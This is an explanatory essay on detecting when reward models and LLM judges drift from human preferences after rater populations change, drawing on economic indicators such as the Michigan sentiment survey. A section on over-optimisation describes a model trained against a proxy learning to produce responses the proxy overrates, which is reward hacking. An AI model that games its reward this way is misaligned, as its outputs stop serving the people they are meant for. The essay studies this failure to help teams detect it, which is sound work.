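# Detecting when reward models and LLM judges stop tracking human preferences after the raters change

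## What reward models and LLM judges copy, and what can change

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce far more text than people can rate, so their developers rely on two substitutes for direct human approval. A reward model is one that developers train on human comparisons to score responses. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or tune to grade another model's outputs. Both are approval proxies, which are models or scores that stand in for a person's approval when a team trains a new model, compares two versions of a product or filters what users see.

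An approval proxy's target is whatever its owners want it to track, either the preferences of a stated population or a stated standard. Information about the target comes from a rater population, the people whose ratings train or check the proxy. They may be contractors at an annotation company, crowdworkers, or users who click a thumbs-up button. The rater population changes when, for example, a lab switches vendors, a crowdwork site gains members in another country, or a product reaches older users. The proxy stays the same because its weights or prompt date from before the change. Whether that matters depends on what the proxy copied from the earlier raters and what its owners wanted it to copy.

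### From comparisons to a reward model

A rater typically sees one prompt with two responses and records which response is better. Some interfaces offer five grades of preference with a tie in the middle, others eight grades and no tie. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, teams usually reduce the answer to a plain "A won" or "B won" before training. They then fit the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns wins and losses into scores:

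P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The difference between the two scores is the preference margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73% and a margin of 2 gives 88%.

Training minimises the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the model assigns a 73% probability to the rater choosing A. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, in which case training pushes the two scores closer together.

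If 100 raters compare the same pair and 56 choose A, the average loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 56% probability for A, a margin of 0.24. The model therefore learns to copy the raters' vote share. More generally, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the preference shares in the data. If some set of scores can reproduce those shares, training recovers those scores exactly, given enough data. Otherwise, for instance when the preferences run in a circle, it finds the closest fit.

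According to the same paper, the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the margins between them, so it doesn't change any predictions. A higher average score after retraining is therefore not evidence that the model's predictions have changed, and comparisons across versions have to use margins or predicted choices.

According to *PEBS* (2026), the standard training loss also drops the index that identifies the rater, so the trained model fits an average rater who may not resemble any real one. Lambert's *Lecture 8* says the model's single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used.

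### How teams build and check an LLM judge

An LLM judge receives the same rating task a human rater would. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe this task as an output to rate, instructions for rating it, and a set of allowed answers, such as "yes" and "no" or "win", "tie" and "lose". The instructions often include a rubric and a few worked examples. The judge returns one of the allowed answers.

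To check the judge, a team collects several human ratings for each item in a validation set, merges them into one label per item (by majority vote, say) and counts how often the judge agrees. The team keeps the model and prompt that agree best with the raters, so even a judge not trained on ratings depends on them. Some judges copy raters more directly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes training a judge to report the share of a population that prefers a response, and proves that under a suitable reward the best such judge reports the true share. That judge gives as a percentage the same vote share that a reward model holds.

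Published checks of judges against human raters tend to be small. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, at least two people labelled each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and the judge matched the merged label 92.67% of the time. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled 90 model responses, with two people labelling each response. The judge agreed with individual raters in 86.7% of comparisons, and the raters agreed with each other in 88.9%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71 between the judge and the raters and 0.76 between the raters.

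A judge's 87% agreement with people is poor on a task where people agree with each other 99% of the time and excellent where they agree 80% of the time, so the human-human figure is needed to interpret it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that studies often score the judge against a merged label but score humans against one another. This makes the judge look better by comparison, because merging averages out individual raters' quirks. They instead hold out each human rater in turn and score that person against the median of the others. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies all fell below this human baseline overall, and three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) brought no consistent gain.

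All of these figures come from particular raters. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of claims and with another on 90.1% to 95.0%. A team that had hired only the second annotator would have reported higher agreement. But the two annotators labelled different claims, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the annotators rather than the claims.

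### Four things that can change

The cause of a change in an agreement rate is usually unclear, because the rate depends on the proxy, the raters, the items, and the instructions or interface, and a change in any one of them can shift it.

The proxy changes when a team retrains a reward model, edits a judge's prompt or moves to a new underlying model. The benchmark's main judge agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of the 300 *AMA-Bench* answers. Swapping one for the other would change about 7% of the grades, even if the human raters did nothing differently.

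The items that raters compare change with each model update, because the updated model produces a new kind of text. Lambert explains that teams want comparisons between responses from their current family of models, since older responses make poorer training material.

The instructions raters receive can strongly affect how much they agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly split 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had low agreement, with a kappa of 0.20. Another group received detailed guidelines on what counts as hate speech, and its kappa was 0.78. A short definition without guidelines did not improve agreement (0.15). Because the groups were assigned at random, the guidelines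 are the only plausible cause of the higher agreement. The answer options also affect the results. Guerdan and colleagues observe that a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one, and adding a "maybe" option would change the tally even if the rater's opinion stayed the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers record a stable preference, some a weak one that forms during the task, and some no preference at all. If so, part of what a proxy copies may be a product of the interface.

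A change of vendor rarely changes only the raters. In Lambert's account of a typical contract, the buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions. The data then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the early weeks are used for calibration, with much of that data discarded. New raters, a new reading of the instructions and newer model outputs all arrive in the same month. A fall in agreement during that month is real, but attributing it to the new raters is a guess until someone has held the other factors constant.

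### Composition change and within-group change

Suppose that only the raters have changed. There are still two quite different ways for the ratings to move.

In a hypothetical comparison of responses A and B, younger raters prefer A 60% of the time and older raters prefer it 40% of the time. Younger raters make up 80% of the old pool, so the overall share preferring A is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. After a change of vendor, they make up 30% of the pool, and the share falls to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%. The majority preference has flipped from A to B. This is a composition change, in which the mix of rater groups shifts while each group's preferences stay the same.

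A within-group change is a change in how the same kind of rater judges the same items, and it can produce an identical overall figure. If the pool stays 80% younger but the younger raters' preference for A falls from 60% to 47.5%, the pool's overall preference for A is again 46%.

| | Before | After a composition change | After a within-group change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger raters' share of the pool | 80% | 30% | 80% |
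| Younger raters who prefer A | 60% | 60% | 47.5% |
| Older raters who prefer A | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Whole pool preferring A | 56% | 46% | 46% |

The two cases need different responses. After the composition change, a team can weight the new ratings back to 80% younger and 20% older and recover the old 56%. After the within-group change, the same weighting gives 46%, because the younger raters now answer differently.

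Without group labels, the team sees only the bottom row and cannot tell the two apart. More votes of the same kind would not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when raters differ, comparisons between two responses cannot identify the underlying mix of preferences, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Recording who rated what, and which group they belong to, is more practical than collecting such rankings.

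The flip is also easy to miss. A reward model that fitted the old pool perfectly has an average log loss on this pair of 0.686 with the old pool and 0.710 with the new one. The new loss is worse than that of always predicting 50% (0.693), but the rise is only 0.024, which a team watching an average over thousands of pairs could well overlook.

A change in the mix of raters can flip the majority only on pairs where the groups fall on opposite sides of 50%. If 95% of younger and 90% of older raters prefer A, a majority will prefer A whatever the mix. The percentages here are invented, but *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several studies in which raters' culture and experience led to drastically different judgments. Disagreement in general is common, and in the benchmarks that He and colleagues re-examined, more than a third of the items lacked high consensus on every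 criterion.

There is less evidence on within-group change, and the best of it comes from tasks other than rating AI outputs. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same six cases in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the same case changed around 6% to 20% of the time, and more often for hard cases. Some participants had moved to simpler decision rules that used fewer of the patients' features, while others seemed merely inconsistent.

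Random rater errors and shifts in one direction affect a proxy differently. If every rater reverses 10% of answers at random, a 60% preference shrinks to 58%. Such reversals pull shares towards 50% but not across it, whereas a shift in one direction can change which response the majority prefers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests one possible source of such a shift, which is that raters who work for long periods under stressful conditions may come to reward different responses. Independent ups and downs would average out over many labels, but the reward model would learn a lasting shift that many raters share. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no measurements yet.

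### Three possible targets

We can't tell whether the proxy in the example has gone wrong until the team states its target, and at least three targets are in use.

If the target is the current raters' preferences, the team should refit the reward model, because it scores A above B and those raters prefer B.

If the target is a wider population, such as everyone who uses the product, the raters are only a sample of it. Röttger and colleagues advise teams to name this "population of interest" before they collect any data. The same ratings can call for different responses depending on who is in that population. If 30% of the product's users are younger, the old pool was unrepresentative, the reward model was wrong from the start, and the change of vendor improved the sample and exposed the error. If 80% are younger, the reward model is right, the new pool is unrepresentative, and refitting the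 model to it would make it less accurate.

The third possible target is a fixed written standard. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a social media company that needs its content policy applied, whatever its moderators believe. Suppose the standard requires answers to express uncertainty, and only response A does so. Every rater who applies the standard should pick A. The 56% and 46% figures are signs that many raters are not following the guidelines, and that the new pool follows them slightly less, so the reward model should copy neither. The remedy is better guidelines or training, and the reward model should keep preferring A.

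Written standards also change. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an evolving document that the company revises as it learns from use and public feedback. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Spec and changed parts of the text where the two disagreed. A team that had checked a judge against the earlier text would need to check it again on the amended parts, even if the raters had stayed the same.

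### New raters or too much optimisation

A proxy can also fail when its raters and target stay the same. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes between a learned reward going stale and a model exploiting it. New raters are one cause of staleness. Exploitation happens when developers train a model to score highly and the model comes to produce responses that the proxy overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A prompt has three possible responses, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The original model produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common responses correctly, so a check on ordinary outputs would find little wrong. But a model optimised hard against this proxy will end up producing the rare third response, and average acceptability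 will drop from 0.74 to 0.40.

Experiments on this kind of failure usually keep the target fixed by design. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons, and then optimised against the smaller models. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the distance the optimised model could move from its starting point. More comparisons from the same source therefore help against over-optimisation, though slowly. They don't help with a change of raters, because another 300,000 votes from the old pool would only confirm more precisely that the old pool prefers A 56% of the time.

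The two failures are easy to tell apart when the raters and the responses don't change at the same time. If the original raters dislike the optimised model's responses but the proxy scores them highly, optimisation is the likely cause. If new raters disagree with the proxy about old responses on which the original raters agreed with it, the change of raters is the likely cause. But a new vendor's first batch usually consists of responses from the newest model, so low agreement on that batch fits either explanation.

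## How economic indicators and surveys stopped tracking what they measured

Economists have relied on proxies for much longer than AI developers have. To predict the economy, forecasters watch things that changed before past recessions, such as interest rates, building permits and consumers' answers to surveys. Several of these indicators worked for decades and then failed. Economists use the term "structural break" for a lasting change in the relationship between an indicator and what it predicts. After a break, they have to work out whether the change was in the indicator, the people whose behavior or answers it reflects, or the world, much as an AI team does when its raters change.

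### The recession index that missed 1990

*A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) describes an index that gave the probability that the US economy would be in recession six months later. Stock and Watson summarised economic activity with four monthly series (industrial production, personal income, sales and hours worked) and forecast its growth over the next six months from seven leading indicators, chosen from a list of 55. They estimated the model on data from January 1959 to September 1988 and published its results every month from May 1989.

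Stock and Watson's model at first forecast growth more accurately than it had in the data used to build it. Forecasts made between October 1988 and April 1990 missed by an average of 1.1 percentage points at annual rates, compared with 2.3 points in the original data. Over the next twelve months the average miss was 5.0 points. In August 1990 the model forecast growth of 3.6% for the following six months, but activity shrank at a rate of 7.3%. In September, when the recession had already begun, the model's index put the probability of a recession six months later at 3%.

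Stock and Watson then tested possible explanations for the model's failure. Replacing early economic figures, which are often wrong, with revised ones typically changed the model's forecasts by less than 0.4 points. Looser definitions of a recession made little difference. Having too many parameters was not the cause either, because much simpler indexes built from the same seven indicators failed just as badly.

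The remaining explanation was the choice of indicators. Three of the seven were interest rates or gaps between them. Before the recessions of 1973, 1980 and 1981, ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points less than one-year bonds, but in July 1990 they yielded 0.4 points more. Stock and Watson's interpretation is that earlier recessions since 1969 had followed tight monetary policy, with the central bank raising interest rates to slow the economy, and that the interest-rate indicators had reflected this. Policy was much looser before the 1990 downturn, which came with a collapse in consumer and business confidence and the prospect of war in the Persian Gulf. The indicators still measured monetary policy well, but this recession had other causes.

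Using more indicators wouldn't have helped much. Almost all of the 45 that Stock and Watson examined did badly, and an equally weighted average of 41 forecasts, one from each leading indicator, was hardly better than forecasting the same growth every month. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one indicator to the next, but most of these indicators were wrong in the same direction.

A few indicators did give warning, including building permits, help-wanted advertising, stock prices and the University of Michigan's measure of consumer expectations. When Stock and Watson rebuilt the index around seven such indicators, it gave recession probabilities of 84% to 92% for the summer and autumn of 1990. But the rebuilt index would have done worse than the original on earlier recessions, with little warning of those in 1969 and 1974 and only ambiguous signals in 1979 and 1981.

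Stock and Watson (2003), in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Do During the 2001 Recession?*, report that stock prices, unemployment claims and the gap between long and short interest rates predicted slower growth in 2001, though none predicted how sharp the slowdown would be. Housing starts and consumer sentiment gave no early warning. In the 1990 recession, the interest-rate gap had misled forecasters, while housing starts and consumer sentiment had been useful. *The 2001 US recession* (2004) finds, however, that models using an official composite of leading indicators performed particularly well in 2001, even with only the data available at the time.

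The problem was foreseeable to some extent. In a comment printed with the 1993 paper, Kenneth Wallis recalls that Christopher Sims had questioned the new index's heavy dependence on interest rates in 1989. Sims could raise this objection from a list of the index's components, without needing a failed forecast.

### Why the paper-bill spread failed

*Indicator Properties of the Paper–Bill Spread* (Friedman and Kuttner, 1998) examined the failure of one of the seven indicators, the gap between interest rates on commercial paper (short-term, unsecured company debt) and Treasury bills (short-term government debt). It found that the gap averaged 0.88 percentage points in the six months before recessions and 0.43 points in ordinary months.

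The spread gave two wrong signals around 1990. It stood at recession levels from mid-1987 to mid-1989, when no recession came. It then narrowed and did not noticeably widen again until after the recession had begun in July 1990.

Friedman and Kuttner tested four explanations with a statistical model that splits each month's movement in the spread into parts due to output, prices, monetary policy, default risk and the amounts of debt on the market. Their results support two of the explanations: Stock and Watson's, that tight money did not cause this recession, and another, that the spread moved for reasons unrelated to the business cycle. In the late 1980s companies borrowed heavily to finance buyouts, which increased the supply of commercial paper. Treasury bills became scarcer because the federal deficit shrank from $221 billion in 1986 to about $150 billion in each of the next three years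 and foreign central banks were buying bills to support the dollar. Both changes widened the spread between the two interest rates. After mid-1989 they reversed, and the spread narrowed when it should have been widening.

The evidence went against the other two explanations. Fear of default had little influence on the spread in those years. If investors had come to treat paper and bills as interchangeable, the amounts of each on the market should have affected the spread less than before, but they affected it slightly more.

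The first false alarm would have been hard to diagnose from the spread alone, since a widening caused by buyouts looks the same as one caused by tight money. Friedman and Kuttner could tell the two causes apart because they also had records of how much of each kind of debt was outstanding. A team that records only its judge's agreement rate would likewise have trouble telling why the rate changed.

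### The false alarm of 2022 to 2024

From late 2022 to late 2024, ten-year Treasury bonds yielded less than three-month bills, a pattern many forecasters treat as a warning of recession. The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes a composite called the Leading Economic Index, which fell for nearly two years from the spring of 2022. No recession followed in 2023 or 2024.

Economists have offered several explanations. Years of bond-buying by central banks may have held down long-term interest rates, which would be another case of the supply of securities moving a spread. The Leading Economic Index gives a lot of weight to manufacturing, while spending on services kept the economy growing. Both explanations are plausible, but a single episode can't show whether these indicators have stopped working or just given one false alarm.

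### A survey moves from phone to web

For its Surveys of Consumers, the University of Michigan asks Americans every month about their finances and the economy, and combines the answers into an Index of Consumer Sentiment. In 2024 it moved the survey from phone to web. This move is the closest of these cases to a change of raters, because the people answering and the way they answered both changed within a few months.

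By then, a completed phone interview took more than 90 dialled numbers and over three hours of an interviewer's time (Hsu, 2024, *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release*). Joanne Hsu, the survey's director, had two safeguards for the switch to web interviews: her team had run a separate monthly web survey alongside the official phone survey since 2017, and it phased in the change, with web interviews making up 25% of the sample in April, 50% in May, 75% in June and all of it from July.

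Moving the survey from phone to web changed several things at once, as switching annotation vendors does. The old sample came from random mobile phone numbers and the new one from postal addresses. According to Ricottone's notes on the *Surveys of Consumers Technical Report*, the web version also asks for the adult who owns or rents the home, whereas phone interviewers used a different screening procedure. Web respondents also answer without an interviewer, whose presence tends to draw out more favourable answers.

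To see what the overlap could reveal, it helps to write an indicator's reading as

reading = a + b × (what the reading should track) + noise

A change in the intercept a shifts the indicator's level. If the slope b falls towards zero or the noise grows, the indicator loses predictive power. Correlation does not depend on a, so if every web reading were exactly 9 points below the phone reading, the correlation between the two series would still be 1.

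Hsu reported a correlation of 0.97 between the phone and web versions of the index. This is good evidence that the two series rose and fell together, but it does not show whether they were at the same level. The overlap also exposed a problem with one question that a comparison of the headline index alone would have missed. When the survey asked people how they expected their incomes to change, the phone and web answers had a correlation of only 0.14. Between 22% and 29% of phone respondents expected no change, while the web share ranged from 18% to 62%. Hsu advised users to interpret the phone and web results for that question separately.

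### How far did the level shift?

In May 2024, when the University of Michigan did half its consumer sentiment interviews on the web, its preliminary index fell from 77.2 to 67.4. MNI's *Phased Transition To U.Mich Survey Collection Should Minimize Impact* noted that some people suspected the switch to web interviews had caused the drop.

Later that year the economists Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi estimated the effect of the switch by comparing the scores of phone and online respondents in the months when the survey used both, adjusting for demographic differences. They concluded that the switch had lowered the index by 8.9 points, or more than 11%, according to Econbrowser's *Why So Glum?* (2024). *The effect of online interviews on the University of Michigan Survey*, on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, gives the standard error as 2.39, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 14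 points.

On that estimate, each step of the phase-in lowered the index by about 2.2 points, which would explain less than a quarter of May's preliminary fall. The phase-in therefore prevented a sudden drop, as Hsu's team intended, but it also made the break harder to see. The University of Michigan's July 2026 results page for the survey gives 4.8 points as the smallest statistically significant monthly change. Each of the four steps would be too small to distinguish from noise, even though they add up to almost 9 points.

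Cummings and Tedeschi estimate the shift at 18.7 points for the questions about current conditions and 2.6 points, not statistically significant, for those about expectations. Kawa (2024), in *Unhappy, old, online Americans are spoiling the national economic mood*, quotes them as attributing the shift mainly to the questions on personal finances and on buying durable goods.

The comparison is weaker because respondents weren't randomly assigned to answer online. People over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those aged 18 to 24. Cummings and Tedeschi adjusted for age, but they couldn't adjust for differences the survey didn't record. Their best supporting evidence comes from the polling company Morning Consult, which asks the same questions and has always done so online. Its index looks very similar to Michigan's once the 8.9 points are added back to Michigan's.

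Michigan's own analysis found a difference of 6.6 points, according to Axios' *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others*, which is well within Cummings and Tedeschi's margin of error. The university still declined to adjust the index. In *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024), it argues that phone and web responses show the same trends and turning points, that the effect varies by question, so no single correction would suit everyone, and that researchers can make their own adjustments from the published individual responses. The first point is true but doesn't address Cummings and Tedeschi's objection, since they agreed about the trends. The second is a good argument against a single constant, but it is in tension with describing the differences as minor.

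Whether the index set a record low in May 2026, when it fell to 44.8, depends on the choice of correction. The previous low was the official phone reading of 50.0 in June 2022. Adding either 8.9 or 6.6 points to the 2026 figure, to make it comparable with a phone reading, gives 53.7 or 51.4, both above the previous low. But *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* (Hsu, 2026) gives an experimental web reading of 46.3 for June 2022, and when web readings are compared with each other, May 2026 is the lowest on record.

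The two methods disagree because the gap between phone and web was only 3.7 points in June 2022, so a constant correction estimated in 2024 doesn't fit 2022. I would trust the like-for-like comparison more because it doesn't assume a constant gap. But the web samples before 2024 were much smaller than the official ones, and 1.5 points is a small difference for this survey, so the data support no stronger claim than "about as low as June 2022."

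Hsu also examined whether the mix of respondents had changed. The share calling themselves Republicans fell below its historical range, but only in March 2025, after the change of president and well after the switch. Party is an unreliable label because about one in five people name a different party when interviewed again six or twelve months later. Hsu therefore looked at where respondents live, which is more stable. In the last nine years of phone interviewing, the share of respondents in consistently Democratic counties exceeded the share in consistently Republican ones by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 8 to 10 points in the population. Among web respondents, the difference was under 10 points. By that measure, web respondents represent the country better than phone respondents did, so part of any difference between the two groups may come from the removal of an old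 error.

### The link with spending broke earlier

Economists follow consumer sentiment largely because it used to help predict consumer spending. In *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago measured that link over rolling ten-year windows. The correlation between the University of Michigan's sentiment index and annual spending growth averaged 0.69 before 2020 and has since dropped to almost zero.

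The web survey can't have been the original cause, because the sharp fall came in 2020, four years before the switch. The Conference Board's separate index of consumer confidence also lost much of its correlation with spending, which fell from an average of 0.60 to about 0.35. Adding back 8.9 points wouldn't restore the correlation, because adding a constant to every value in a window wholly after the switch doesn't change the correlation in that window.

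Econbrowser, an economics blog, reached a similar conclusion by predicting sentiment from unemployment, inflation and the tone of economic news, using data up to March 2024. Actual sentiment in the following months was far below the prediction, and the change of method explained possibly less than half of the shortfall. The official series was unstable around 2020 and 2023, and it also showed a break in 2024 caused by the change of method. Correcting the series with Cummings and Tedeschi's constant removed the 2024 break but not the earlier instability.

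The Chicago Fed built a corrected index from Michigan's and five other measures of sentiment. Compared with that index, Michigan's was about 10 points too low just after the switch, in line with the other estimates, and 25 to 30 points too low by early 2026. If that is right, the gap is now far larger than the move to the web alone could explain. The Chicago Fed reaches the same conclusion, because nearly all of its comparison measures also come from online data.

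But the figure depends on what counts as an error. The Chicago Fed's model treats any persistent movement unique to the Michigan index as measurement error. If Michigan's respondents have a real grievance that the other measures capture less well, the model will subtract that too. The corrected index also draws 93% of its variation from Morning Consult, so it comes close to replacing one survey with another.

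The correction has not clearly restored the index's usefulness either. The Chicago Fed forecast spending growth six months ahead, using only the data available at each date since 2022. The corrected index generally gave better forecasts than the original, but for most of the period both did worse than a model with no sentiment measure. The corrected index did better than that model only in late 2025.

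The Michigan index may still measure sentiment accurately even if it predicts sales poorly, because people can be gloomy and keep spending. Whether it has failed depends on whether its users wanted to measure mood or predict sales. An AI team can face the same ambiguity if its reward model still predicts which answers raters prefer but no longer predicts whether users come back.

### The Lucas critique

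In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason why statistical relations break. An economic equation summarises how people behaved under the policies of its day. People act on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy changes their behaviour, and with it the equation's coefficients. In symbols,

outcome = F(conditions, θ(λ))

where λ is the policy in force and θ stands for the coefficients, which depend on it. An equation estimated under one policy can forecast well for as long as that policy lasts and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new one. The standard example is inflation. Higher inflation once went with lower unemployment, but when governments tried to exploit this, workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment faded.

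The failures of 1990 are only loosely related to this. A relation that held when tight money caused recessions failed when something else caused one, but Stock and Watson's explanation doesn't require anyone to have changed their behaviour in response to a policy. The Michigan switch is even less related, because the survey's operators changed the respondents and the interview, and nobody was reacting to the index.

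The closest match to Lucas's argument in AI is over-optimisation, because training a model against a score changes the responses being scored. A change of raters is a different problem unless the raters are reacting to the proxy. For example, if a vendor starts paying bonuses to raters who agree with the client's existing judge, raters have a reason to guess what the judge would answer. Agreement will rise, and the client will learn less about what the raters prefer.

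### What carries over to reward models and judges

None of these economists tested their methods on AI ratings, so the lessons carry over by argument only.

The lesson of 1990 that carries over best is that a good recent record is weak evidence of how a proxy will perform when conditions change. Suppose a judge favours long answers, and the current raters like thorough answers, which happen to be long. The judge will keep agreeing with them. If the next raters prefer brevity, its agreement will fall, and the earlier record could not have shown this because every rating in it came from people who liked thoroughness. A panel of judges offers little protection if the team chose them all for agreeing with the same raters, just as averaging 41 indicators offered little in 1990. It is more useful to raise Sims's kind of objection, by identifying what the proxy relies on and who might not share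 that preference.

Level shifts matter less for reward models than they did for Michigan. In a pairwise comparison the same rater judges both responses, so a rater who is harsher about everything still picks the same winner. A judge that gives marks out of ten is more exposed. If a team uses lenient raters to set a minimum average mark of 8 for releasing a model, that threshold will be wrong for stricter raters, but moving it by a constant would correct it. An uneven shift like Michigan's, which was large on some questions and negligible on others, is the dangerous case for both kinds of proxy. Raters who are stricter only about long answers will change which response wins. Teams should compare old and new raters separately for each type of item, as Hsu's team did for each question.

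The analogy is weakest on the amount of data. The years from 1959 to 1988 contained only five US recessions, and nobody could rerun 1990 with tighter monetary policy to see whether the indicators would have worked. An AI team can collect thousands of ratings. With 2,000 independent comparisons, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The team can also experiment by giving old responses to the new raters and new responses to the old ones.

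Two survey methods can be compared directly only while both are running. Michigan can compare 2026 with 2022 on equal terms only because it was already running a web survey in 2022. It stopped phone interviews in June 2024, so nobody can now find out what a phone survey would have shown in May 2026, which is partly why estimates of the error still range so widely. Similarly, once an annotation team leaves at the end of a contract, nobody can find out how it would have rated new outputs, so the old and new teams have to overlap before the switch.

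A lab can also have many ratings but few changes to learn from. A lab with 300,000 ratings from three successive vendors has changed vendors only twice. It can measure quite precisely how each change affected its proxy, but it has even less evidence for predicting the effect of the next one than Stock and Watson had with five recessions.

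## How much ratings depend on who gives them

A lab that has changed vendors only twice can still learn from studies in which different kinds of people rated similar material. The most useful number in them is the gap between rater groups, because it limits how far a composition change can move a rating. When a pool consists of two groups,

shift in the pool's rating = change in one group's share × gap between the groups

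In the earlier example of younger and older raters, this is 0.5 × 20 = 10 percentage points. Published gaps range from almost zero to large enough to change the order of a chatbot ranking.

### Age and the ranking of chatbots

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 chatbots by 23,404 people in the US and UK. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose the better model or called a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. The researchers recruited people from 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, such as Americans aged 18 to 34 or British Labour supporters.

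Every participant has an age, an ethnicity and a political leaning, so a plain comparison of Democrats with Republicans would mix politics with age. HUMAINE's hierarchical model separates them. It gives each chatbot a baseline skill θ, and then an adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political group. For a particular participant, chatbot i's advantage over chatbot j is

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

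where uᵢ is the sum of chatbot i's three adjustments for that participant. The probabilities of a win for i, a tie and a win for j are proportional to e^η, ν and e^−η, with ν setting how common ties are. The model also learns from the data how much the adjustments vary on each axis, and it pulls them towards zero where the evidence for a group is thin, so that a few odd ratings don't make a group look eccentric. A last step weights the groups by their census shares, which is post-stratification.

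A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second with the younger group and tenth with the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older participants.

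Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preference, or chance alone, could move one of them several places. But each stratum had a similar number of comparisons (between 1,848 and 2,636), so chance should add about as much to the ethnic and political figures as to the age figure. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain why the age figure is about twice as large.

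The cause of the age gap is less clear. Participants chose their own topics, so some of the gap may come from older and younger people asking about different things rather than from differences in taste. Both would affect ratings for a product that gains older users, because new users bring new questions. If a vendor's raters all work from the same prompts, a change in their ages would affect ratings only through taste.

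The authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it gains if AI developers conclude they need representative samples. The authors have released the data, so others can check the age result.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues found hardly any difference between groups in a task with more personal content (*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, 2026). They had ten people judge each of 2,262 short dilemmas, with 550 people taking part in total, mostly in the US and UK. Participants chose between two actions, one of which expressed a trait (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness). In one dilemma, a manager who is terrified of layoffs asks whether to admit it to an equally frightened team.

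Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. American and English raters both chose it 42% of the time. The widest gap between age groups was on empathy, at 47% for people aged 18 to 34 and 41% for those aged 45 to 54. Even that gap is uncertain, because each rater gave about 40 judgments, so a few unusually empathetic young people could have produced much of it.

These averages could conceal a lot of disagreement. Suppose younger raters choose the empathetic action 52% of the time in half of the dilemmas and 32% in the rest, while older raters do the reverse. Both groups average 42%, yet they are 20 points apart on every dilemma. This is more of a concern because the researchers had a language model write some dilemmas so that the trait-expressing action would seem better and others so that it would seem worse, which pushes any group's average towards the middle. The result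 is good evidence against a general tilt, such as young people favouring empathy everywhere. It is much weaker evidence on whether groups prefer different actions in particular dilemmas, which matters because a reward model trains on individual items.

### Four earlier datasets

Several datasets from 2022 to 2024 include each person's ratings and background, whereas earlier practice was to merge the ratings into one label. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) collected hate-speech ratings of tweets. According to the summary in *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), more conservative raters gave anti-Black statements lower toxicity scores than other raters did, and gave texts in African American English higher scores. Averaging over both kinds of text would have hidden some of the difference between the two groups of raters.

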